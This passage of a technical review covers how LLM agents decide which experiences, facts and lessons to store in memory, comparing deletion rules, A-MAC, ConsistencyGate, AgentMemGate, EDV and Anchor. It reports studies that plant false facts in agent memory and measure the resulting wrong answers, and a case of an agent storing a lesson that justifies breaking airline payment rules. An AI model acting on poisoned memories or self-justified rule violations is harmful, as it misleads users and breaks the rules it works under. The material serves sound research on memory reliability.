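The other rule looks at how well the agent did when it used an entry. Let *R* be the number of tasks that have retrieved the entry, and let Φ be the evaluator's score for each of those tasks, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent deletes the entry if

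*R* ≥ *n* and (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ*ᵣ*) / *R* ≤ β.

The minimum *n*, set at five, stops the agent from deleting an entry after one unlucky task. With the strict gate, EHRAgent used β = 0.7, so it would delete an entry that had served six questions with four answered correctly, a score of 0.67, but keep one with five correct answers out of six. The driving agent instead deleted an entry if the plans made with it were on average more than 5 metres from the recorded paths.

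The researchers also combined the two rules. According to Ida's slides, the combined rule deletes any entry that fails either test, which is consistent with it leaving smaller stores than either rule alone. The researchers' 2025 formula instead multiplies the two tests, which would mean deleting only the entries that fail both.

The next table again gives success rates, with the number of entries in brackets. Two of the figures without deletion differ in the last decimal place from those in the first table. The paper has the same discrepancy.

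| Gate and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Strict, by frequency | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Strict, by usefulness | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Strict, both rules | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |
| Model judge, no deletion | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
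| Model judge, by frequency | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Model judge, by usefulness | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| Model judge, both rules | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |

Deleting rarely used entries cut the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points. This rule doesn't judge quality, so a bad evaluator can't corrupt it, but it also won't remove a wrong entry that is used often. The losses were larger in the 2026 results, where using the rule with the strict gate reduced intrusion accuracy from 85.40% to 80.80% and synthetic success from 70.95% to 67.65%.

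The effect of deleting entries by usefulness depends on the evaluator. With the strict check and both rules together, EHRAgent reached 42.88% with 248 entries, four points better than with all 1,012. With the model judge, deleting by usefulness reduced intrusion accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, well below the fixed store's accuracy.

That last store ended with 1,115 entries, more than the 1,083 it held when the agent deleted nothing. The judge must therefore have approved more answers than before, although the agent was getting fewer of them right. The damage probably happened because the same judge scored each entry's usefulness, so the rule kept entries that led to answers the judge approved and removed entries that led to correct answers it rejected. Xiong and colleagues likewise attribute the removal of good examples to the judge's limited knowledge of the task. They suggest training the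 judge on the task, as they later did with the 300 labelled attempts.

The 2026 paper describes the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored entries, but they are free only if the agent finds out whether those tasks succeeded. In these experiments the strict evaluator got that information from the answer key, and an agent in use would need another source. The labels are also imprecise. When EHRAgent retrieves four entries and fails, the failure counts against all four, so an entry that happens to match hard questions will score badly even if the entry itself is good. Even so, usefulness scores seem informative. *MemRL* (2026), which describes an agent that learns such scores while it works, reports a strong correlation between them and task success.

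### Correct entries that make poor examples

The strict filter admitted only attempts that matched the answer key, yet deleting some of the stored attempts improved the results. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to misaligned experience replay, in which a stored task looks like the new one but needs a different solution. For example, a query that counts patients who ever received a drug could be correct and still mislead an agent asked to count patients who received it within two months of a diagnosis.

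To test the idea, they took the retrieved entry whose output most resembled the agent's own on each task, and compared the entries the agent later deleted with those it kept. The stored task was about as similar to the new task in both groups, but the deleted entries' outputs were much less similar to the agent's. So the rule was removing entries that the agent retrieved often but could not follow. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, and Ida points out that a better search method might have avoided many of these bad matches without deleting anything.

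In one of two harder tests, the researchers sorted the health and driving tasks into three clusters and presented one cluster after another, so the kind of task changed abruptly. Performance stayed close to its level on the mixed sequence. On health records, the combined rule did better than the usefulness rule alone, perhaps because an entry that helped with old questions keeps its usefulness score after those questions stop, while the frequency rule removes it.

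In the other test, EHRAgent could keep only 100 entries, the size of its starting store. Whenever the store was still too large after the frequency check, the agent removed the entry with the lowest average usefulness. It still performed much better than it did with a fixed store of the same size. An agent with a reliable evaluator can therefore improve with experience by replacing entries, without a larger store.

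### How far the results carry over

The largest gains all depend on the strict check, which is an oracle that always has the right answer. When the agent got a question wrong, the strict gate discarded the attempt, but an operator who had the answers could do better by storing the correct one instead. The strict results therefore show how much a very accurate gate helps, but nobody could run this system on questions with unknown answers.

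Even with a fixed store of good entries, the health agent got 83% of its questions wrong and the driving agent failed on 59% of scenes. Under add-all, most of what they stored was bad from the outset. A stronger model would produce mostly good entries, and storing everything might then beat a small fixed store. On the BIRD database questions, which Asadolahi and colleagues' agent got wrong a little less than half the time, storing every attempt with a grade worked slightly better than no memory. Xiong and colleagues didn't test an agent without memory, so their results don't show whether add-all is worse than no memory.

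The 2025 version repeats part of the driving experiment on the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and finds the same trends. Those runs covered the fixed store and the strict gate, with and without deletion. They support the value of good filtering, but they didn't include add-all or the model judge, so they don't test whether bad filtering harms a stronger agent as much.

No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on a model from 2026. The closest newer evidence comes from experiments that plant errors in an assistant's memory, which *MemDoctor* (2026) reports for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles text and images. Distorting a stored fact raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers quoted the distorted record. The increase was 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and 10 points when another record or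 a saved image did. If the same holds for records of attempts, an agent that retrieves one entry at a time, such as AgentDriver, is especially vulnerable to errors in its memory.

Planted errors don't always last. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tracks them through conversations with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B. Every successfully planted error was still in memory one round later, and its effects then faded gradually. Some errors stopped appearing in the models' ordinary replies but stayed in memory, and a targeted question could still bring them out, so a developer who watched only the replies could easily miss them.

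## Checking extracted facts before storage: A-MAC and ConsistencyGate

The strict filter that helped Xiong and colleagues' agents depended on an answer key. An assistant that saves facts from conversations doesn't have one, but it can consult the conversation. Two gates from 2026 do this differently. A-MAC (Adaptive Memory Admission Control), which researchers at the software company Workday introduced in March, combines five signals, most of which predict whether a fact will be useful later. ConsistencyGate, which Zhang and Li introduced in July, has a model rate how strongly the source supports the fact.

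### How A-MAC scores a fact

A-MAC splits a conversation into separate facts, replaces pronouns and vague dates with specific ones, and discards greetings. It then gives each remaining candidate five scores between 0 and 1:

- Future usefulness comes from a single LLM call, which rates whether someone could act on the fact, whether it would help with likely follow-up questions, and whether it records a lasting preference or constraint.
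- Factual confidence measures how closely the candidate's wording matches an earlier turn. It uses ROUGE-L, a score that depends on how many words two texts share in the same order.
- Novelty is 1 minus the candidate's similarity to the closest entry in the store.
- Recency starts at 1 when the conversation mentions the fact and halves about every 69 hours.
- Content type comes from pattern-matching rules that favour preferences and statements of identity over passing states such as a mood.

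The gate adds the scores together, each multiplied by a weight:

*S* = *w*₁ × usefulness + *w*₂ × confidence + *w*₃ × novelty + *w*₄ × recency + *w*₅ × type.

The weights sum to 1, and the candidate passes if *S* reaches a threshold. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and thresholds on labelled conversations and kept the one with the highest F1, which had a threshold of 0.55. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (the share of admitted candidates that should have been admitted) and *R* is recall.

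*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* doesn't list the learned weights, so the example below uses weights from zeph_memory's *admission.rs* (2026), the source code for a version of A-MAC in the open-source agent Zeph. In it, someone wrote "Alice graduated from MIT in 2012" ten hours ago, and the assistant extracted exactly that sentence. The scores for usefulness, novelty and type are invented.

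| Signal | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Confidence | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Novelty | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Recency | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Type | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | 0.77 |

The total is well above 0.55, so the fact enters the store.

When a candidate is more than 0.85 similar to an existing entry but differs in content, A-MAC treats the two as conflicting, keeps whichever has the higher score and merges them. The score mostly measures usefulness, so a false candidate can displace a true entry. The published pseudocode differs from this description. It still stores a conflicting candidate that passes the threshold but scores lower than the existing entry, so the store then holds both versions.

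### What A-MAC's results measure

The researchers tested A-MAC on 30 conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for long-term memory. The conversations contained about 1,500 candidate facts, and the researchers kept 225 of them for the final test. The labels come from tasks that depend on memory, so they mark whether the assistant will need a fact later, not whether it is true. Admitting a false statement could therefore count as correct if a task refers to it.

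| Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 | under 1 ms |
| MemGPT | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 2,765 ms |
| MemoryBank | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.452 | 2,843 ms |
| A-MAC, equal weights | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.476 | 2,916 ms |
| A-mem | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 3,831 ms |
| A-MAC | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 | 2,644 ms |

A-MAC has a higher F1 than the earlier memory systems MemGPT, MemoryBank and A-mem. It also takes 31% less time than A-mem, which makes several LLM calls for each candidate.

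The comparison leaves out add-all, which would have been a harder baseline to beat than random admission. The published percentages fit a test set in which 72 of the 225 candidates were needed. They would also fit 36, but then the random gate would have admitted only 16% of candidates, although the researchers had set it to 30%. If 72 is right, storing everything would give an F1 of 0.48, higher than every gate in the table except A-mem and the trained A-MAC. A-MAC would have admitted 70 of the 72 needed facts and 98 of the 153 others, an odds factor of about 0.66 for keeping out unneeded facts.

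Removing the content-type signal reduced F1 from 0.583 to 0.476. Removing any other signal reduced it much less, to 0.555 without novelty, 0.560 without usefulness, 0.568 without confidence and 0.570 without recency. The LLM call that rates usefulness takes 2,580 of the 2,644 milliseconds. A-MAC would still beat A-mem without it, and the remaining rules and text comparisons take under 65 milliseconds together, so a developer who cares about speed might reasonably drop the call.

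The published F1 scores are also inconsistent. The paper splits the same 225 candidates into personal and professional conversations and reports F1 scores of 0.482 and 0.338. The F1 of a whole set must lie between those of its two parts, so these scores cannot come from the same decisions as the headline 0.583. The ranking of the gates may still be right, but small differences between their scores deserve little weight.

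### Rating support instead of usefulness

ConsistencyGate ignores whether a fact will be useful. Its prompt gives a model the source and the candidate, tells it not to use outside knowledge, and asks for a rating from 0 to 1. A rating of 1 means full support, 0.5 means partial or ambiguous support, and 0 means that the source contradicts the candidate or does not support it at all. The gate asks five times and admits the candidate if

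(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅) / 5 ≥ 0.7.

A candidate rated 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.8 and passes, while one rated 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.6 and fails.

A faster version asks a yes-or-no question once and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. The score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. This version takes 23 to 28 milliseconds per fact, compared with 264 to 363 for five ratings.

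The faster version worked at least as well as repeated ratings on short, structured text, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. On long conversations, it did worse with every model tested. With Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in the experiments, 40.0% of the facts it admitted were false, compared with 34.1% with five ratings. Zhang and Li therefore recommend the faster version for documents and the output of software tools, and repeated ratings for dialogue.

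### Tests with planted errors

To measure contamination, the researchers created candidate facts that they knew to be false. For LoCoMo-Contam, they took 50 facts from ten real conversations of 400 to 700 turns and had an LLM change one detail in each fact. For example, "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago". MSC-Contam does the same with 41 facts from the personas assigned to speakers in shorter conversations. The third benchmark, MemContam, is synthetic and has 1,000 true and 1,000 false facts about five short invented texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft log.

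In every test, half the candidates are false, so the odds that a candidate is false are 1, and the odds factor equals the odds that an admitted fact is false. For LoCoMo-Contam, those odds are 34.1 / 65.9 = 0.52. Multiplying them by recall gives the false-admit rate.

| Benchmark | False share under add-all | False share with gate | Recall | False-admit rate | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
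| LoCoMo-Contam | 50% | 34.1% | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MSC-Contam | 50% | 36.7% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MemContam | 50% | 1.2% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On real conversations, the gate roughly halved the odds of contamination. The samples are small, and with sampling error alone, the true odds ratio for LoCoMo-Contam could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85.

The two real-conversation benchmarks have similar odds factors, but the gate rejected a much larger share of true facts on LoCoMo. It kept 93% of the persona facts, which are explicit, but rejected 42% of the true LoCoMo facts, which are often only implied or spread over many turns. For example, it gave a score of zero to the true statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the stored evidence was a longer sentence mainly about something else.

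If the assistant made fewer mistakes, the gate would discard many more true facts for each false one it kept out. Suppose the assistant extracts 1,000 facts, 50 of them false. At the LoCoMo-Contam rates, the gate would keep out 35 false facts and discard about 400 true ones. At the MSC-Contam rates, it would keep out 23 false facts and discard about 70 true ones. Whether either result is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false memory does compared with a missing one.

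Some of the admitted "false" facts were true, because the agent extracts a fact from each altered statement and can leave out the altered detail. In one case the altered detail was a date, but the extracted fact was only that Jon and Gina attended a dance class together. The benchmark still counted this admission as an error, so the real gate may be somewhat better than the table suggests.

Zhang and Li call the synthetic result an upper bound because errors in that benchmark are unusually easy to find. Some of its false facts end with a clause that contradicts them, in some cases "which is incorrect". Qwen2.5-32B wrote the facts and also checked them in the main experiment. The source texts are short and unambiguous, and the gate receives ready-made facts, so the test doesn't measure the effect of extraction errors.

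On the synthetic data, the gate raised F1, which here measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0.474 to 0.840. On the real conversations, F1 barely changed, rising from 0.227 to 0.230 on LoCoMo-Contam and from 0.338 to 0.356 on MSC-Contam. The researchers had already put the correct version of every tested fact directly into the store, bypassing the gate. The agent could find the right answer whatever the gate did, so the test measures neither the full benefit of rejecting a false fact nor the harm of rejecting a true one.

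The gate retrieved its supporting evidence from memory, so that design also meant it was checking candidates against a store the researchers had filled with the right answers. In ordinary use the store may contain earlier errors, and Chen and colleagues found that such errors can lead this kind of check to admit falsehoods.

All three benchmarks keep the share of false candidates fixed, no matter how contaminated the store becomes. They therefore measure how well the gate filters, but not the feedback loop in which stored errors lead to more false candidates. Under add-all, contamination on MemContam stayed at 50% throughout a hundred turns, whereas a real loop could raise it.

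The choice of model made a large difference on the real conversations:

| Model | LoCoMo-Contam false share | Recall | Odds factor | MSC-Contam false share | Recall | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 36.7% | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gemma4-31B | 18.9% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 26.9% | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Llama4-Scout | 29.7% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 40.0% | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 32.1% | 0.93 | 0.47 |

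Gemma and Scout used a varying threshold here, so the comparison isn't exact. Recall on LoCoMo-Contam was poor with every model. On unaltered LoCoMo conversations, where a gate can only do harm by rejecting true facts, answer quality fell from 0.239 to 0.202 with Scout but only from 0.271 to 0.267 with Qwen.

### Whether a usefulness score can detect a false fact

Zhang and Li argue that gates like A-MAC cannot tell false claims from true ones. If the source says that Alice graduated in 2012, the false claim that she graduated in 2015 is just as relevant, novel and recent as the true one. They conclude that usefulness-based criteria are "structurally blind to contamination". But their description of A-MAC omits its factual-confidence signal, whose stated purpose is to keep unsupported claims out of the store.

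The balanced version of ROUGE-L is twice the number of words that two texts share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both. In the earlier example, "Alice graduated from MIT in 2015" shares five of its six words with the six-word source, so its confidence is 10 / 12 = 0.83 instead of 1. With a weight of 0.2, this lowers the total only from 0.77 to 0.74, and the false date still enters the store. A gate that used only the confidence signal would also admit it at a threshold of 0.55.

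A true paraphrase scores lower than the false date. "Alice completed her MIT degree in 2012" has seven words and shares four with the source, so its confidence is 8 / 13 = 0.62 and, with the other scores unchanged, its total is 0.69. Negation is also hard to detect. Adding "not" to "The user is allergic to peanuts" leaves a ROUGE-L score of 0.92, although it reverses a potentially important fact.

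The signal is better at detecting complete inventions. "Alice owns a sailing boat" shares only her name with the source and gets a confidence of 0.18. But the signal has a weight of 0.2, so it can lower the total by at most 0.2. If the other scores stay the same, the invention still passes with 0.61. A separate minimum for confidence would stop it. So A-MAC's signal can pick up some falsehoods, but Zhang and Li are close to right about errors that change a single detail, the kind their benchmarks contain.

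No published result settles the question directly. Zhang and Li compared their gate only with add-all and random admission, not with A-MAC. Removing A-MAC's confidence signal lowered F1 by 0.015, but the labels in that test record whether an item was needed later, so the drop doesn't measure how many false facts the signal caught.

Zeph's version of A-MAC omits the comparison with the source. According to zeph_memory, a message starts with a confidence of 1 and loses 0.1 for each hedging expression it contains, such as "maybe" or "I think". An honest expression of doubt therefore scores lower than a falsehood stated without hedging. Text in languages other than English receives no penalty.

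With the example settings in Zeph's documentation, the gate would reject very little. It skips the call that rates usefulness if the total score, with usefulness counted as 0.5, is at least 0.5. A message from the assistant without hedging words scores 0.57 even if the store already contains an exact copy. A developer who installs a gate called A-MAC should check what its confidence score measures.

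A gate that checks only support has the opposite weakness, since it will store trivial remarks that nobody will need. Zhang and Li describe the two kinds of gate as complementary, and a developer could use both. *When to Forget* (2026) proposes a third option called Memory Worth, a score that the system updates after each retrieval according to how the task turned out. The score relies on evidence of usefulness rather than a prediction, but that evidence is available only after the entry has been stored.

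### What repeated ratings can remove

Rating a fact several times reduces the effect of chance misjudgements. Suppose each rating is either 0 or 1, and the model gets it wrong 20% of the time, independently. With one rating, a false fact has a 20% chance of being stored. With five, it needs at least four favourable ratings to reach an average of 0.7, and the chance falls to 0.7%. A true fact also needs four, so its chance of being stored falls from 80% to 74%.

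The check can also catch random extraction errors. If the assistant misreads 2012 as 2015 once, a fresh comparison with the source will probably expose the mistake. However, more ratings will not correct a misjudgement that the model makes every time.

Repeating the ratings helped little in Zhang and Li's experiments. On the synthetic data, increasing the number of ratings from one to ten reduced contamination from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen, while it stayed at 0.2% with Llama-3.3-70B. Contamination would have fallen much faster if the errors had been independent, so most of the remaining mistakes were probably ones the model made repeatedly. In the conversation tests, the same model extracted and checked the facts, so it could miss its own extraction errors.

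*Too Consistent to Detect* shows that agreement between samples is a poor way to detect such errors. It tested a method that measures how much a model's answers vary, and scored it by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The questions covered trivia and science without a source text, so the error rates may well be lower when a model can read the evidence.

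A different model may help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But a model that would not make a mistake itself may still accept it from another, which may explain why Asadolahi and colleagues found that stronger judges often erred where the original model had. *Too Consistent to Detect* avoided this problem by training a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the answer. For one set of self-consistent errors, combining this classifier with one for the original model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88.

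Adding ratings or using another model doesn't catch the error when the source itself is false. If a user misremembers a date, the conversation fully supports the wrong date, and every rating should be 1. Zhang and Li warn that people may treat entries that passed the gate as verified facts, which would be especially risky in medicine, law or finance.

### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold ought to admit fewer candidates of better quality, but this holds only if better candidates get higher scores. A-MAC's scores fail this test over much of their range. The table covers the validation data that the researchers used to choose the threshold. The published precision and recall imply that 36 of those candidates were needed, and they give the counts in the third column:

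| Threshold | Candidates admitted | Needed facts among them | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 93 | 35 | 38% |
| 0.55 | 83 | 34 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 76 | 30 | 39% |
| 0.70 | 42 | 16 | 38% |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 removes 41 candidates, of which 18 (44%) were needed. The share needed among the 42 that remain is lower, so the stricter threshold would make this store smaller and slightly worse.

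For ConsistencyGate, the threshold mattered more than the number of ratings. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced contamination on the synthetic data from 6.9% to 1.2% with Qwen and from 14.3% to 0.3% with Scout. Most of the improvement came between 0.5 and 0.7, where the gate stops admitting facts that the model rates as only partly supported. Raising the threshold to 0.9 made almost no further difference. The researchers report this comparison only for the synthetic texts. The best threshold could be quite different for real conversations, where the gate already rejects many true facts.

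Zhang and Li also offer a threshold that rises as the store fills:

threshold = 0.4 + 0.4 × (entries in store / capacity).

With room for 500 entries, the adaptive threshold is 0.4 at the start and 0.6 when the store is half full. They recommend it only when a developer can't tune a fixed value. With Qwen, it left 5.9% contamination on the synthetic data, compared with 1.2% for a fixed threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold over time also seems backwards for an agent that learns from its own outputs, because the gate is most lenient early, when an error has the most time to spread.

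### Errors that nobody planted

A changed country or date is a convenient test case, but assistants also make subtler mistakes. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 unedited memory entries that LLMs had written from conversations in LoCoMo and *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that separately measures errors in extracting, updating and using memories. Of the 391 entries that they could label, 78 (about 20%) were unsupported or contradicted before any gate filtered them.

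They then had models check each entry against the evidence. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Check | Supported entries kept | Unsupported entries admitted | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the passages cited for the entry | 90.4% | 84.6% | 0.94 |
| Also against other earlier passages | 90.1% | 80.8% | 0.90 |
| The same, with each claim and relation listed | 90.7% | 76.9% | 0.85 |

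An odds factor of 0.94 would reduce the bad share only from 20% to about 19%, and one of 0.85 would reduce it to about 17%. The difference between the two factors is small enough to be due to chance. Across the three models tested, the checks admitted between 59% and 89% of unsupported entries. Liu and Zhao did not test ConsistencyGate, and they used different models and prompts, so the type of error doesn't fully explain the gap from ConsistencyGate's odds factors of 0.52 and 0.58. The gap is still a good reason not to expect results from planted errors to carry over to an assistant in use.

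Many natural errors combine facts that are true separately. A user may have moved to Boston and started a new job, but the entry "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" adds a cause that nobody mentioned. A checker that finds support for both facts may overlook the added cause. A checker may also reject true entries because it sees too little evidence. Nearly 60% of the entries that seemed unsupported by their cited passages had support elsewhere in the conversation. When the checker could see more of the history, the share of these entries that it kept rose from 58.0% to 95.5% with Gemma-4-31B. Extra evidence is therefore a good way to avoid losing true facts, even if it does little to keep false ones out.

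Plans pose a different problem, because a statement can be faithful to the source and still not be true yet. *AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions maybe moving to Seattle, the assistant records Seattle as the user's home, and weeks later it makes a booking in the wrong city. A support check might correctly reject "The user lives in Seattle", but it can't hold the plan until the user confirms or abandons it.

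AgentMemGate adds that option. It sorts statements into speculation, completed events, corrections and everything else. It keeps speculation outside the store with a description of what would confirm or cancel it, and a model checks each later message against that description. In 60 test conversations, an ungated system that recorded statements literally stored 87.5% of unfulfilled plans as current facts while their outcome was open. With the gate it stored none, and its accuracy on questions about the user's current situation rose from 65% to 95%.

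Better wording alone achieved much of this. An ungated system that recorded plans as plans stored only 2.5% of them as current facts and was 88.3% accurate. On a harder set of 147 conversations, the gate still let 3.4% to 5.7% of unfulfilled plans into the store as facts.

The choice of prompt also affects how well the gate works. Sharma and colleagues tested how well different prompts identify statements that should update a user's profile. Sorting statements by type gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for asking whether the fact is true now and 0.62 for asking whether the assistant should store it.

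## Checking the lessons an agent draws from its own attempts

An airline's agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit, and the booking system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores a lesson to reorder them and try again. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a lesson can be wrong even when the record behind it is accurate. The trajectory correctly shows the attempted payment and the rejection, but the agent's explanation of the rejection is wrong. A gate that checks facts against a source could confirm every event and still miss this error.

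A stored lesson is called a self-confirmation trap if the task's rules or the environment's feedback show that the agent did something wrong, and the lesson recommends or justifies doing it. If a payment fails, for example, an accurate note of the failure is not a trap, and neither is advice to use a credit card instead.

To measure the harm, the researchers picked new customer-service tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson known to be misleading. They ran the agent 60 times each with the lesson, without it, and with a corrected version.

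| Lesson in the prompt | Runs repeating the error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the same error in 30% of runs without the lesson, so the lesson reinforced a mistake the agent already tended to make. Correcting the lesson helped more than removing it, but a gate that only accepts or rejects lessons cannot correct them. These are selected cases, and the 60 runs may cover far fewer than 60 different tasks.

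### Several attempts, a separate writer and two votes

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), divides the work among three language models. Two of them each attempt the task twice, without seeing the other's attempts. If one pays with a certificate and fails while the other pays with a gift card and succeeds, comparing their attempts shows the real cause of the failure.

The third model, which did not attempt the task, reads all four trajectories along with the rules and the feedback from the agent's tools. It picks the best attempt, putting compliance with the rules ahead of accuracy and efficiency, and writes one to three lessons, including when each one applies.

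The two models that made the attempts then review each lesson separately. Their instructions are to reject by default and to accept only specific, useful advice that the trajectories support. A lesson enters the store only if both accept it. Nobody reruns the task to see whether the advice works.

The design has two weak points. The reviewers may still hold the misconceptions that caused their own failures. The review prompt also puts the task's rules and previously stored lessons in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake an old bad lesson for a rule.

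### What EDV gains and where the gain comes from

Zhu and colleagues tested EDV mainly on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared it with an agent that had no memory and with three other ways of writing lessons. In direct self-reflection, the agent attempts a task once and stores its own lessons. ReasoningBank also uses one attempt but first has the model judge whether that attempt succeeded. RB-MaTTS compares four attempts by the same model.

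In the table, "repeated tasks" are tasks the lessons came from, and "new tasks" come from the same three businesses but were not used to write the lessons. The last column covers shop tasks with at least one failed attempt and gives the share of stored lessons that human annotators judged to be traps.

| Method | Success on repeated tasks | Success on new tasks | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% | – |
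| Direct self-reflection | 77.7% | 76.5% | 22% |
| ReasoningBank | 79.0% | 77.9% | 16% |
| RB-MaTTS | 82.3% | 81.1% | 11% |
| EDV | 86.6% | 85.1% | 5% |

Lessons from a single self-reviewed attempt gave almost no benefit on new tasks. EDV's lessons kept most of their benefit, which suggests they were more than stored answers. On MMTB, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, EDV scored 58.1, compared with 55.7 for RB-MaTTS and 51.6 without memory. On the web-navigation benchmark Mind2Web, EDV raised the share of correct steps by 2 to 4 points over RB-MaTTS, but the agent still completed fewer than 5% of whole tasks.

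Most of the improvement came from EDV's lessons before the review vote. On repeated shop tasks, the agent succeeded 82.2% of the time without memory, 87.1% with EDV's lessons but no review, and 88.6% with the review. Adding the same two-vote rule to RB-MaTTS raised its score only from 86.0% to 86.4%. When one model filled all of EDV's roles, the score was between 86.6% and 87.1%, so using different models may matter about as much as the review. Differences this small could be chance, and the researchers don't report how much the scores in these comparisons varied across repeated runs.

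The review uses few tokens (the units of text that a model processes) compared with the attempts. Building the store took 1.85 times as many tokens as direct self-reflection with the review, and 1.75 times as many without it. An agent with EDV's lessons then used 21% fewer tokens per shop task than one without memory.

### What a second reviewer adds

To isolate the effect of the vote, Zhu and colleagues applied different acceptance rules to the same candidate lessons, 20% of which human annotators had judged incorrect.

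| Rule | Correct lessons kept | Incorrect lessons admitted | Odds factor | Incorrect share of store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Reviewer A alone | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 10% |
| Reviewer B alone | 88% | 32% | 0.36 | 8.3% |
| Both must accept | 82% | 12% | 0.15 | 3.5% |

If the reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept an incorrect lesson 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the time. The actual figure was 12%, so the second vote helped about as much as it would if their errors were unrelated. If A had also accepted every incorrect lesson that B accepted, the pair would have admitted 32% of incorrect lessons, the same as B alone.

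Asadolahi and colleagues' judges, by contrast, tended to share mistakes on factual questions. EDV's reviewers could read the rules and see how the system responded, so they probably relied less on shared knowledge. But the sample may be very small. The percentages would fit a set of 125 candidates in which 25 were incorrect and both reviewers accepted three of those 25.

Unanimity also has a cost. Out of every 100 candidates, the pair rejected 32, and about 14 of those were correct.

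An invented example shows how much a group of reviewers depends on its members making independent mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of good lessons and 40% of bad ones. In the first case, all their mistakes are independent. In the second, a fifth of bad lessons fool every reviewer, and each reviewer independently accepts a quarter of the rest, so each still accepts 40% of bad lessons overall.

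| Reviewers | Good lessons kept | Bad admitted, independent errors | Odds factor | Bad admitted, shared errors | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 40% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 81% | 16% | 0.20 | 25% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 73% | 6% | 0.09 | 21% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 59% | 1% | 0.02 | 20% | 0.34 |

When the reviewers share errors, they can reject at most 80% of bad lessons, however many vote. Each extra reviewer still rejects some good lessons, so using more than three shrinks the store and raises the proportion of bad lessons in it. To improve the store further, a developer needs a different kind of evidence.

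### Replaying the decision behind a lesson

One way to check a lesson is to measure how it changes the agent's behaviour. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Anchor, a memory system that tests each lesson this way before storing it. After each task, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as good or bad in hindsight, and writes a lesson about it. Anchor then restores the exact prompt from that moment and measures how likely the model is to choose each available action, first without the lesson and then with it.

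Let *P* and *Q* be the two sets of probabilities. The size of the shift is

*M* = H((*P* + *Q*) / 2) − ½ H(*P*) − ½ H(*Q*),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. *M* is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 if the two sets do not overlap at all. A lesson must pass a test of size and a test of direction:

- For a good decision, *M* must be at least 0.05. The original action must rank first with the lesson in place, and its probability must rise by at least 0.04.
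- For a bad decision, *M* must be at least 0.12. Either the probability of the original action must fall by at least 0.10, or a different action must rank first.

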